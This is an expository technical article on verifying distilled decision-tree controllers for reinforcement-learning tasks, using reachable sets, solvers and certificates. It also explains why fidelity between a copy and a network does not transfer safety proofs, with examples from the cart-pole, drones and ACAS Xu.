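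*Zonotopes* avoid this loss. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, and it contains every point c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξ_m g_m in which each ξ lies between −1 and 1. A parallelogram is a zonotope with two vectors. When the next state is a linear function of the current one plus a constant, the verifier only has to transform the centre and the vectors, and the result is exact. But when the verifier cuts a zonotope at a tree's threshold, the pieces are usually not zonotopes, so it has to enclose each piece in a slightly larger one. König and colleagues, whose tool VESPA supports both shapes, prefer zonotopes when the dynamics strongly link the variables and boxes when the tree switches actions often.

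The number of sets is a bigger problem than their shape. If every box straddled one threshold at each step, there would be 2²⁰⁰ boxes after 200 steps, or about 10⁶⁰. VESPA deletes any box that lies inside another box with the same action, which loses no states. Some other tools also merge boxes that fall in the same leaf into one larger box. Merging saves memory but causes more false alarms, and König and colleagues don't use it.

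The researchers measured the excess in 18,581 boxes from real verification runs on the cart-pole. The median excess after one step was at most 0.02% of the box's width in any dimension. Small excesses add up over many steps, because a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action. The researchers then split the part of the starting region that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes, and the proof got further in 16 of 21 cases. Some of the "unsafe" verdicts therefore come earlier than they should.

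### Giving the whole question to a solver

The other common approach is to write the tree, the dynamics and the requirement as one set of constraints and pass it to a solver such as Z3. The translation is simple because each path through a tree is a list of inequalities. The solver then searches for a run that violates the requirement. If it proves that none exists, the policy is safe. If it finds one, that run is a counterexample. If it times out first, it remains unknown whether the policy is safe.

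The simplest such check concerns a single decision. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if it chooses the same action in every state whose variables each differ from that state's by at most ε. For a tree, the verifier computes the distance to the nearest point in each leaf with a different action and takes the smallest distance. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree. The resulting distances were between 0.5 and 2.8, with an error of at most 10⁻⁵. Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took between 12 seconds and more than an hour to find the distance to within 0.1.

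The researchers trained the network in that comparison separately, on the tree's seven input variables, because the network the tree had copied takes screen images as input. Robustness is also a much weaker property than safety. For example, a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses every game. Bastani and colleagues checked robustness mainly because doing so needs no dynamics model, which they did not have for Atari Pong.

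In the researchers' simplified Pong, the state consists of the ball's position, its velocity in two directions and the paddle's position. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. The researchers used Z3 to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from each return, so checking 40 steps is enough to prove that the policy never loses, however long the game lasts.

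The translation into constraints can contain mistakes. The formula published in Bastani and colleagues' paper joins the rules for different regions of the state space with "or" where it needs "and". A reviewer pointed out that this makes the formula true whatever the ball does. Z3 could not have proved anything from it, so the program presumably used the correct version.

The cart-pole proof had no such returning argument, so it covered only ten steps, or a fifth of a second. It used a linear approximation of the dynamics that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but it did not bound the approximation's error. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore applies only to the linear system.

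*MoËT* (2019) repeats the check, under the same assumptions, for a policy made of several small trees. A linear formula determines which tree is used in each state, so the policy has slanted boundaries. Verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

The ten-step check rules out only the crudest failures. With the standard constants, a policy that always pushes the cart in the same direction drops the pole after about nine steps. König and colleagues found that all six of their near-perfect cart-pole policies pass the check, including the one that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

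A longer horizon makes the solver's task much harder because the constraints contain a separate copy of the policy for every step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares encoding the whole horizon at once with computing reachable sets a few steps at a time. The second approach is often more tractable, but errors in the sets accumulate, so the result may be too pessimistic.

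### Solvers built for trees

Z3 is a general-purpose solver that makes little use of the structure of trees. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with Veritas, a solver designed for *tree ensembles*. An ensemble adds up the scores that several trees give each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

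Their method groups states that share the same answers to a few yes-or-no questions, or *predicates*, such as "is the truck to the left of the depot?", instead of following boxes step by step. For each pair of groups, Veritas checks whether the policy can lead from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of these links connects a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps. If a chain does exist, it may be a false alarm, because one link can enter a group at one state and the next can leave from a different state. The program then adds predicates to split the groups and repeats the check.

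Jain and colleagues tested this on block-stacking, transport and aircraft-parts logistics problems, and on a small wheeled robot. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and another general solver, except on the smallest problems. The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the networks they had copied, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the proof for the ensemble succeeded, sometimes within seconds, while the network's verification had not finished after 12 hours. The ensembles chose the same action as the networks in nearly all test states, except on some of the logistics problems.

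In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller use the same problems, but only those with whole-number variables. They store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact format in which identical parts share memory. Their program computes the successors of all states it has reached, checks them for unsafe ones, and stops when nothing new appears. On a medium-sized block-stacking problem with an ensemble of 20 trees, it took 138 seconds, while the method of Jain and colleagues took 3,153. For one policy on the largest block-stacking problem, no method could determine whether the policy was safe within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Schubert and Höller could show only that no unsafe path has 28 steps or fewer.

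### Certificates that replace the calculation of runs

A proof can also work without tracing the system's paths. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to every state, much like an energy. It is zero at the point where the system should come to rest, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path of the closed loop. Because V never rises, a path cannot leave a set of the form V ≤ ρ that lies within the region where these conditions hold, so every such set is an invariant. All paths inside it also approach the resting point, a property called *stability*.

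For example, suppose a controller makes a variable x change at the rate −x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change of V is

2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. Every start in that range therefore leads to x = 0, and the proof needed no simulation.

In several dimensions a computer has to find V. *Sum-of-squares* optimisation does this using the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Finding such a decomposition means solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient algorithms exist. Both the dynamics and the certificate have to be polynomials, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes.

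Bastani and colleagues used this method to prove that a decision tree controlling a cart-pole is stable, but they could not use a tree copied from a reinforcement-learning network. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, and neither the network nor its copy brought the system to rest. They instead copied a classical controller that computes its actions from a model of the cart. The new tree had three nodes and a linear formula in each leaf.

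The optimisation used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics and took 3.9 seconds. It found a stable region that includes the box of states in which all four variables lie between −0.03 and 0.03. A method that checks states one small cell at a time ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller. But cart-pole episodes start with each variable anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, and the box fills only 13% of that range of starting states. The proven region extends beyond the box in some directions, but the reported result does not show that it contains every starting state.

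The Lyapunov function applies to the formula in the tree leaf that contains the resting point, and Bastani and colleagues take the part of the stable region that lies in this leaf. But a path can leave the leaf on its way to rest, and the tree then applies a different formula. A complete proof would require shrinking the region until an entire set V ≤ ρ fits inside the leaf.

When the goal is only to avoid unsafe states, a *barrier certificate* is enough. This is a function B that is at least zero on all starting states, negative on all unsafe states, and increasing along the system's path wherever B = 0. The system therefore cannot move from states where B is positive to states where it is negative. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose these certificates, along with controllers for the systems that needed them.

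In one of their examples, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and has to avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers quickly proved that the controller stays within its limits, that all starting points lie inside the circle and that the unsafe disc lies outside it. The remaining condition, that B increases everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Its third attempt was correct and showed that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

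The method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, and solvers alone would have left 22 of those 81 unfinished. Cao and colleagues also avoid a weakness of sum-of-squares optimisation, which can accept a slightly wrong certificate because it computes with rounded numbers. For a tree policy, the engineer would have to check the condition on the boundary separately in each leaf that the boundary crosses.

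### Repairing a policy by hand

When a proof fails and the verifier has found a real counterexample, the engineer can use it to locate the fault. In simplified Pong, the counterexample was a missed ball. Bastani and colleagues traced it to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Z3 then proved that the policy never loses. They found that lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine also removed the problem. Each proof took less than five seconds.

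One reviewer asked why anyone would change the paddle rather than the policy. On a real machine, a longer paddle would require new hardware, but the extra question in the tree would not. The tree was easy to repair because it was small enough to read and had only one fault. The original network did not fail in the run that Z3 found, though the researchers could not rule out failures in other runs.

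### Finding the moment when the mistake happened

A policy often needs to be repaired at an earlier state than the one where it fails. Suppose a car moves a whole number of squares per step, and braking lowers its speed by one before each move. At speed 3 with two squares left before a wall, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is certain because even with full braking it moves two squares and then one more. One step earlier, with five squares left, it could still have stopped, so the repair has to change what the policy does there.

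König and colleagues built VESPA around this idea. For every box, the verifier records the actions that led to it. When a box enters the unsafe region, the verifier takes only the unsafe part of the box and undoes the recorded actions one by one, which gives a set of earlier states.

In the one-variable example, suppose the tree's threshold were 0.2 instead of 0. States up to 0.2 would then move up by 0.3 and land between −0.1 and 0.5, and the part above 0.4 would violate the requirement. Subtracting 0.3 from that part gives the starting states that the policy handles wrongly, those between 0.1 and 0.2.

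VESPA then continues training the tree with ordinary reinforcement learning, but half of the episodes begin in states traced back from violations. Each traced region is equally likely to be chosen, however small it is. Failures that normal training might never encounter therefore become frequent. The other half of the episodes begin from the usual starts, to preserve what the policy already does well. After 100,000 simulated steps the verifier checks the new tree, and the program keeps it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

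On the cart-pole, the program goes back ten steps from each violation, and an episode that reaches an unsafe state is penalized an extra 100 points. König and colleagues started from trees made with SYMPOL, the direct training method, and ran the loop up to 11 times per tree. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with only the usual starting states.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
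|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole: runs that ran out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain car: runs with a complete proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. Trees trained with them averaged 85.1 safe steps after two rounds, a level the other trees took ten rounds to reach. Much of the final gain also appeared without counterexamples, through more training and the rule that a tree must not get worse. The true difference may be larger than the table shows, because the runs with counterexamples hit the memory limit more often and their results are lower bounds.

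No tree reached the target of 200 steps. The average proof covers less than two seconds of balancing, and the average return fell by 73 points. König and colleagues suspect that the return fell because the additional training ended each episode at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. If so, the trees became safer during the first 200 steps but performed worse afterwards. The researchers also excluded 13 training runs in which the first verification ran out of memory before it found a violation, so the averages cover only trees in which the verifier could find one.

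Trees copied from a network did no better in the first verification. König and colleagues used VIPER to make 21 of them, with 2 to 128 leaves each. None was proved safe for 200 steps, and the researchers found failing runs for 20 of them among 100 million sampled starting states.

### Why the mountain car was easier

Unlike the cart-pole, which has to avoid danger, the mountain car has to reach a goal by getting out of its valley within 200 steps. At first, the verifier could prove that it would do so from an average of 55.7% of the starting region. After at most five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every permitted start. König and colleagues report that related proofs for this task covered only 15% to 30% of the starts.

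Here a failed proof nearly always meant a real fault. In a separate test with the original trees, the researchers simulated 1,024 episodes from each of 2,737 small starting regions that had no proof, and in 98.6% of those regions at least one episode missed the goal.

The starting region helps explain the success. The car always starts at rest, so only its starting position varies, and the researchers could divide the range of positions into 16,384 intervals and verify each one separately. On the cart-pole, all four variables vary at the start, and dividing each of them as finely would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

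The same growth limits the method on larger systems. The computation increases with the number of state variables, the size of the tree and the length of the horizon. On the cart-pole, the verifier ran out of memory on a data-centre graphics processor. König and colleagues expect progress to come from more compact ways of storing the sets. Their method also requires known dynamics to compute the next states and to trace violations back.

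### Changing only the faulty boxes

Further training can damage parts of a policy that were working. VESPA detects this by repeating the proof, but it may then have to discard the new tree and try again. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, avoids retraining by changing the policy's action only in selected boxes.

The method is applied to a type of controller that engineers can train like a neural network and then convert exactly into a digital circuit. The circuit rounds its inputs to a limited number of levels, which divides the states into boxes, and the controller takes the same action throughout each box. A repair adds logic to the circuit that overrides the action in particular boxes.

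Suppose the boxes in the faulty one-variable example are intervals of width 0.1. The repair would change the action between 0.1 and 0.2 from +0.3 to −0.3. States in that interval would then land between −0.2 and −0.1, and the policy would again keep x within [−0.4, 0.4].

ReachECO finds such changes by combining a forward and a backward search:

1. It computes the reachable boxes step by step until the current action in some box would lead to a violation.
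2. It looks for another action in that box that avoids the violation. After the new action the system may be in any of several boxes, and each of these needs a safe action of its own.
3. If no action works, it goes back one step and searches again, this time for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. When it finds one, it changes the policy and resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the change affects.

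As it runs, the program collects regions from which it has proved that no available action can prevent a later violation, such as the car's state with two squares left. It then treats these regions as unsafe too, so it can detect a dangerous action earlier.

Repairs can conflict because two violations may require different actions in the same box, so the program keeps all the requirements it has found and looks for a policy that meets them all. If the boxes reachable at some step all lie within those reachable at the step before, the program has found an invariant, and the repaired policy is safe for an unlimited time, as in the one-variable example with its original threshold.

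Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any policy it certifies is safe in the dynamics model. If the program tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists that can be proved safe using the enlarged boxes. It can still return "unknown" for a repairable policy, because the extra space in the boxes may make a safe continuation look unsafe. In tests, the method repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, a two-dimensional docking manoeuvre and a car moving in a plane.

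## Why a proof about the copy does not carry over to the network

If an engineer keeps the network in control and offers the proof about the tree as evidence, they have to explain why the proof applies to a different policy. High fidelity is the usual explanation, but it does not establish safety because fidelity is an average over sampled states. A single bad state barely changes that average but is enough to refute a safety claim, which covers every state the closed loop can reach.

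### How much protection fidelity gives

Start the network and the copy in the same state and expose both to the same random disturbances. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, so the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Now suppose the network's run enters an unsafe state within H steps. If the policies had agreed at every step until then, the copy's run enters the same unsafe state. Otherwise, they disagreed at some earlier step. Therefore

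P(network fails) ≤ P(copy fails) + P(at least one disagreement in H steps).

The chance of at least one disagreement is no greater than the sum of the chances at the individual steps. If ε is the average disagreement rate over the H steps, this sum is Hε, so

P(network fails) ≤ P(copy fails) + Hε.

If the copy is proved safe, its failure probability is zero and only Hε remains.

The rate ε has to be measured on states that one of the two policies visits. Either policy can control the system during the measurement, because the runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same under both. Measuring agreement on an even grid of states, or on points scattered around the recorded ones, does not give a valid ε.

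The bound is low only if the copy almost always agrees with the network. On the cart-pole, a fidelity of 99.9% over 500 steps gives Hε = 0.5, so the network could fail in half of all episodes. For an aircraft controller that makes one decision per second, keeping Hε below the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would require fewer than one disagreement per 3.6 trillion decisions.

Faults in the copy do not carry over to the network either. Bastani and colleagues found that the tree missed a ball in simplified Pong, but the network did not fail in the same run. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar problem with small copies of 27 aircraft networks. The method accounts for a proven limit on how far each copy's output can differ from the original's, so a "safe" verdict carries over to the original. But nine copies came out "unsafe", which left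 the safety of their originals undecided.

### A nearly perfect copy of an unsafe network

In the one-variable example, a position x starts between −0.4 and 0.4, and each step adds the action to it. The tree outputs −0.3 if x is above 0 and +0.3 otherwise, so x never leaves the starting interval. Suppose the safety limit is |x| ≤ 0.5, and the tree is a copy of a network that outputs the same actions except when x is above 0.39, where the network outputs +0.3. If x is 0.395, the network's action moves it to 0.695, outside the limit.

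If all starts are equally likely, the network fails from 1.25% of them, because the faulty strip is 0.01 wide and the starting interval is 0.8 wide. This fault is hard to detect from the tree's runs, because after one step the state is between −0.3 and 0.3 and never enters the strip again. On those runs, the two policies can therefore disagree only at the first of 200 steps, in 1.25% of runs. This makes ε = 0.0125/200 = 0.0000625, a fidelity of about 99.994%.

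Here Hε is 200 × 0.0000625 = 1.25%, exactly the network's failure rate. No one can derive a tighter general bound from H and ε alone, because the bound is exact in this case. A fidelity test that compared the policies on 20,000 states from 100 complete runs would have a 28% chance of finding no disagreement.

Now take another network that agrees with the tree except between 0.10 and 0.11, where it too chooses +0.3. From there, the state moves to between 0.40 and 0.41, then back down, and repeats this forever. It never leaves the safe set. But this network disagrees with the tree at every other step in 2.5% of the tree's runs, so its fidelity is 98.75% and it disagrees with the tree 200 times as often as the unsafe network does.

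### Five drones and a bound of 4.2

Farooq and Iqbal's work on drones shows how the bound performs on a less artificial task. Five drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages, and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal translated the decision trees, which have a fidelity of 97.9%, into a probabilistic model and checked 18 requirements with a program called PRISM.

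The trees met 16 requirements, including all five on safety, but failed the other two. They captured all three targets in only 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and did not divide up the roles often enough.

With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Strictly, Hε should be even larger, up to 21, because they measured fidelity for each drone separately and the runs diverge as soon as any one of the five drones acts differently.

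The permitted collision risk is 1%, and PRISM calculated a risk of 0.3% for the trees, so Hε may be at most 0.7%. With 200 steps, ε may be at most 0.000035, a fidelity of 99.9965%. If the disagreements of all five drones count, each drone needs a fidelity of about 99.9993%. Reaching even 99.9965% would require reducing the trees' disagreements by a factor of 600.

Even at such a fidelity, arguing from the trees would take more episodes than testing the networks directly. About 430 episodes without a disagreement would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.7% of episodes contain one. About 300 episodes without a collision would show with the same confidence that the networks collide in at most 1% of episodes, however often they disagree with the trees.

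Farooq and Iqbal did in fact simulate the networks directly, in 10,000 episodes:

| Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Capturing all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

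The largest difference, 4.4 percentage points, is for capturing all three targets. All the differences exceed the reported margins of sampling error, some only slightly, so the trees and networks probably behave differently.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that the safety figures match better because of where the disagreements occur. About 68% occurred in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range, but only 7% occurred within two squares of another drone. This is plausible, but a disagreement far from any other drone can still put a drone on a collision course.

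The simulated collision rate of 0.2% has a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so the simulation supports the claim that the networks meet the 1% limit without any help from the trees. The trees' figure of 0.3% is also not a strict upper bound. The model occasionally replaces a tree's action with a random one, and it represents the neighbouring drones by behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that these approximations overestimate the collision rate.

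### Counting the steps before the first disagreement

The copy's run and the network's run are certain to match only until the first disagreement, so when that disagreement happens matters more than how many there are in total. Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues (2021) define the *non-divergent path length* in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers* as the number of steps in a run before the copy first chooses a different action from the network. A copy that disagrees only at step 3 of 200 and one that disagrees only at step 200 both have a fidelity of 99.5%, but their non-divergent path lengths are 2 and 199.

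Abdelzad and colleagues prove that the average length is the same whichever policy is in control. Ordinary fidelity does not have this property because the two policies may visit quite different states after a disagreement.

The measure also gives a tighter bound than Hε, namely the share of runs that diverge before step H. For the safe network in the one-variable example, each affected run contributes 100 disagreements, so Hε is 2.5, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Only 2.5% of runs contain any disagreement, so the network's failure probability is at most 2.5%.

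By this standard, the distillation methods that give the best controllers can give poor evidence about the network. Abdelzad and colleagues compared DAgger, VIPER and plain imitation on the cart-pole, using the same total amount of training data for each. Trees made with DAgger and VIPER disagreed with the network much more often than trees made by plain imitation, and their disagreement had pronounced peaks in the first 20 steps. The ten-step cart-pole proof of Bastani and colleagues falls within those steps.

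Both methods train the copy on the states it enters after its own mistakes. This is useful if the copy will control the machine, but it leaves a tree of limited size with fewer nodes for the states that the network itself visits. After the copy's first mistake, the run also no longer represents the network's behavior. The methods' theoretical guarantees concern long runs, whereas proofs often cover short ones. Plain imitation did even better when Abdelzad and colleagues trained only on the first 40 steps of each run.

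Their own algorithm, non-divergent imitation, takes this further:

1. Draw 25 new starting states and record the network's action in each.
2. Follow every recorded run of the network until the latest tree would choose a different action. If the tree agrees to the end of the record, continue the run in the simulator until the tree disagrees or the episode ends.
3. Train a new tree on these stretches, including the state where the disagreement occurred.
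4. Repeat for 40 rounds and keep the tree with the greatest average non-divergent path length.

The state of first disagreement turned out to be essential. Without it, the training data grew too slowly and the trees diverged much earlier.

Over 50 repetitions per task, the algorithm produced trees that followed the network for longer than plain imitation did with the same amount of training data. The advantage was modest on the cart-pole and clear on the mountain car, where plain imitation produced increasingly large trees that diverged sooner and sooner. On Atari Pong, where a full game lasts about 1,600 steps, plain imitation ended with trees that diverged almost immediately, while the algorithm was still improving after 40 rounds.

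In Pong, some screen images that lead the network to different actions give the tree the same seven input numbers, so no training method can make a tree that uses these numbers always agree with the network. VIPER's Pong tree still got a perfect score, so a tree can do so while behaving quite differently from the network.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared both the actions and the returns of a mountain car network and its copies. They measured returns from a grid of 400 starting states and agreement between actions on a finer grid of 10,000 states. Deeper trees chose the network's action in more states, but the difference in returns grew slightly.

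Grids also give equal weight to states that the system never enters. A copy that agrees with the network on fixed states can still behave differently in the closed loop. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree closely matched the network's forces on a fixed set of recorded states, but chattered once it was in control.

In the one-variable example, every measure of agreement fails to single out the unsafe network:

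| | Network that differs above 0.39 | Network that differs from 0.10 to 0.11 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement on an even grid from −0.4 to 0.4 | 98.75% | 98.75% |
| Agreement on the tree's runs | 99.994% | 98.75% |
| Average non-divergent path length (of 200) | 197.5 | 195.0 |
| Runs with at least one disagreement | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Starts from which the network fails | 1.25% | none |

All four measures record how often or how soon the policies differ, and none depends on what happens after they do. Comparing returns, as Dahlin and colleagues do, could reveal the fault only if one of the test runs starts in the faulty strip and the reward penalises leaving the safe set.

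### Aircraft networks that imitate a table

The same problem arises when the network is the copy. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes, to compute a table of scores for five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table covers 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and previous advisory. Even when reduced, it takes more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

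In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. Decision trees differed from the table in more than 6% of states, even at 100 megabytes.

To make the system faster, the researchers replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final set had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. On average, then, the copy was as safe as the original. But Julian and colleagues point out that such simulations cannot rule out failures, as does *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verification tool of that name.

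An overall agreement rate can also hide where the errors are. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared the tables, entry by entry, with five networks from the set that most researchers use. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those where the tables require one. States that need no turn are easier to learn and far more common, so they dominate the average.

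Some of that gap may instead arise because the networks learned from a different version of the table. Boniol and colleagues used tables with about 90 million entries for each of the five previous advisories, or about 450 million in total, while Julian and colleagues describe a total of 120 million.

Disagreement with the table does not prove that the networks cause collisions. Most earlier verification work checked only single decisions, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the 45 networks in a closed loop with the motion of both aircraft.

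The assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A failure occurs when the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from these failures. They divided all the unsafe states into about 1.27 million sets and calculated, for each possible turn, where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only those that would have led to that turn. They then repeated the calculation from the states they had kept. If no earlier states remain, the unsafe set is unreachable. If the search reaches states where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a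 failure.

The search found such paths, usually in less than a minute. The researchers then replayed them with the original networks, without rounding, and the failures still occurred. In one case, the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way after the system came into range. In another, it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. A third failure probably came from how the inputs represent angles. The angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision.

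Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the system is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This proof, too, covers a modified policy, because it assumes the system rounds its inputs before running the networks. They found a failure of the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Random simulation can miss failures that the backward search finds. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude throughout, and another 100 batches in which the altitude difference changed. The first set averaged about 17 failures per batch. The second averaged 0.07, so at least 93 of its batches had no failures. No failure in the second set occurred with the aircraft's own speed above 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964.

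Bak and Tran checked only the networks, so their results do not show whether the table would have avoided the same failures. Some of those failures may be due to the system's limited range. But the results show that a network can have a near-collision rate as low as the table's and still fail under ideal conditions.

Small copying errors can be dangerous partly because they often occur at the boundary between two actions, which in collision avoidance may separate "climb" from "descend". Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, studied networks that imitate the table of a simplified vertical system. They searched for advisories after which no later advisory could guarantee avoiding a near-collision, although a different choice would have kept such an advisory available. Of 42,032 searches,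 3,957 found one, many of them at boundaries between actions. Some of these cases arose because the test was too strict, requiring the network to switch advisories at one exact point.

Moderate fidelity does not rule out a safe network either. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained networks that gave the same vertical advisory as their table in 94.9% of states. If the agreement were the same on visited states, Hε would be about 2 over a 40-second encounter with one decision per second. Yet they proved the networks safe, assuming that intruders fly level and pilots respond within set limits. They analysed the networks directly, so the proof did not depend on how closely the networks matched the table.

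When the original is a finite table, engineers can also remove every disagreement between it and the copy. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run a network on every entry of a simplified collision-avoidance table and store the entries it gets wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored entries first and uses the network only when the input is not among them. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system matches the table at every grid point. A network that acts on continuous states has no finite list of inputs to check unless engineers round its inputs, which changes the network.

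### What simulated agreement can support

A defender of surrogate verification can fairly reply that the network with the faulty strip is contrived. Farooq and Iqbal's networks did not behave worse than their trees in 10,000 episodes. This is useful statistical evidence, of the same kind as a clean test record.

Suppose the policies agree at every step of 10,000 episodes. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of episodes under the same conditions contain a disagreement, and the network's failure probability exceeds the copy's by at most 0.03 percentage points. This bound holds for every requirement that concerns those steps, including ones the engineer adds later. It is more than enough for a collision limit of 1% but far too weak for a limit of one in a billion, and it does not cover starting conditions that the test could not produce.

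The copy can also help engineers test the network more efficiently. A verifier can find where the tree comes closest to the unsafe region, and engineers can start extra runs of the network there, much as VESPA starts training episodes in states traced back from violations. These tests can find failures that random starts would almost never produce.

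## Bounding the difference between copy and network

Fidelity measures how often two policies disagree, but safety depends on how far those disagreements drive their runs apart. Suppose the network's run stays within 0.05 of the copy's run from every starting state, and a verifier proves that the copy's run always stays more than 0.05 from the unsafe region. Then the network is safe too, even if it rarely chooses the same action as the copy.

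Such a bound is hard to establish for a network that no verifier can analyse, so researchers have estimated it from sampled runs.

### Widening the copy's reachable sets

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that control a system from camera images. In two of its three tasks, the input is a 64-by-64-pixel image and a velocity. A verifier cannot follow such a network through the closed loop, because nobody has practical equations for how the 4,096 pixels change from one step to the next.

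The researchers copied each network into small networks that read the physical state, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum, instead of images. Training the copies requires data that pair each image with the true state, which an engineer could record in a test facility with extra sensors. The copies have only two layers of 20 neurons, so a verification tool can compute their reachable sets by enclosing their outputs with polynomials.

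The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a copy on the network's actions.
2. Compute the copy's reachable sets for all permitted starts.
3. Draw k random starts, run both the network and the copy from each, and record the largest distance between the two runs at any step. This gives k gaps.
4. Choose the share α of runs that the bound may miss, and take the r-th smallest gap, where r = ⌈(k+1)(1−α)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
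5. Widen every reachable set by this gap and check the widened sets against the requirement.

The surrogate here is a small network rather than a symbolic model, but steps 3 to 5 use only its runs and reachable sets, so they would work the same way for a decision tree.

The rule in step 4 comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method. With k = 99 and α = 0.05, r is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 gaps. If a new run starts from a random state drawn in the same way, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 gaps, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. This holds regardless of how the network works or how the gaps are distributed.

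The rule gives no finite bound if r is greater than k, so it needs a minimum number of runs. For α = 0.05, the minimum is 19, and with 19 runs the bound is the largest gap observed. For α = 10⁻⁹, the minimum is about a billion.

### Comparing runs or comparing actions

Geng and colleagues also tried a version that compares actions. For each random start, they recorded the largest difference between the actions that the network and the copy chose in the same state. The verifier then recomputed the reachable sets, letting the copy's action vary by the resulting bound at every step.

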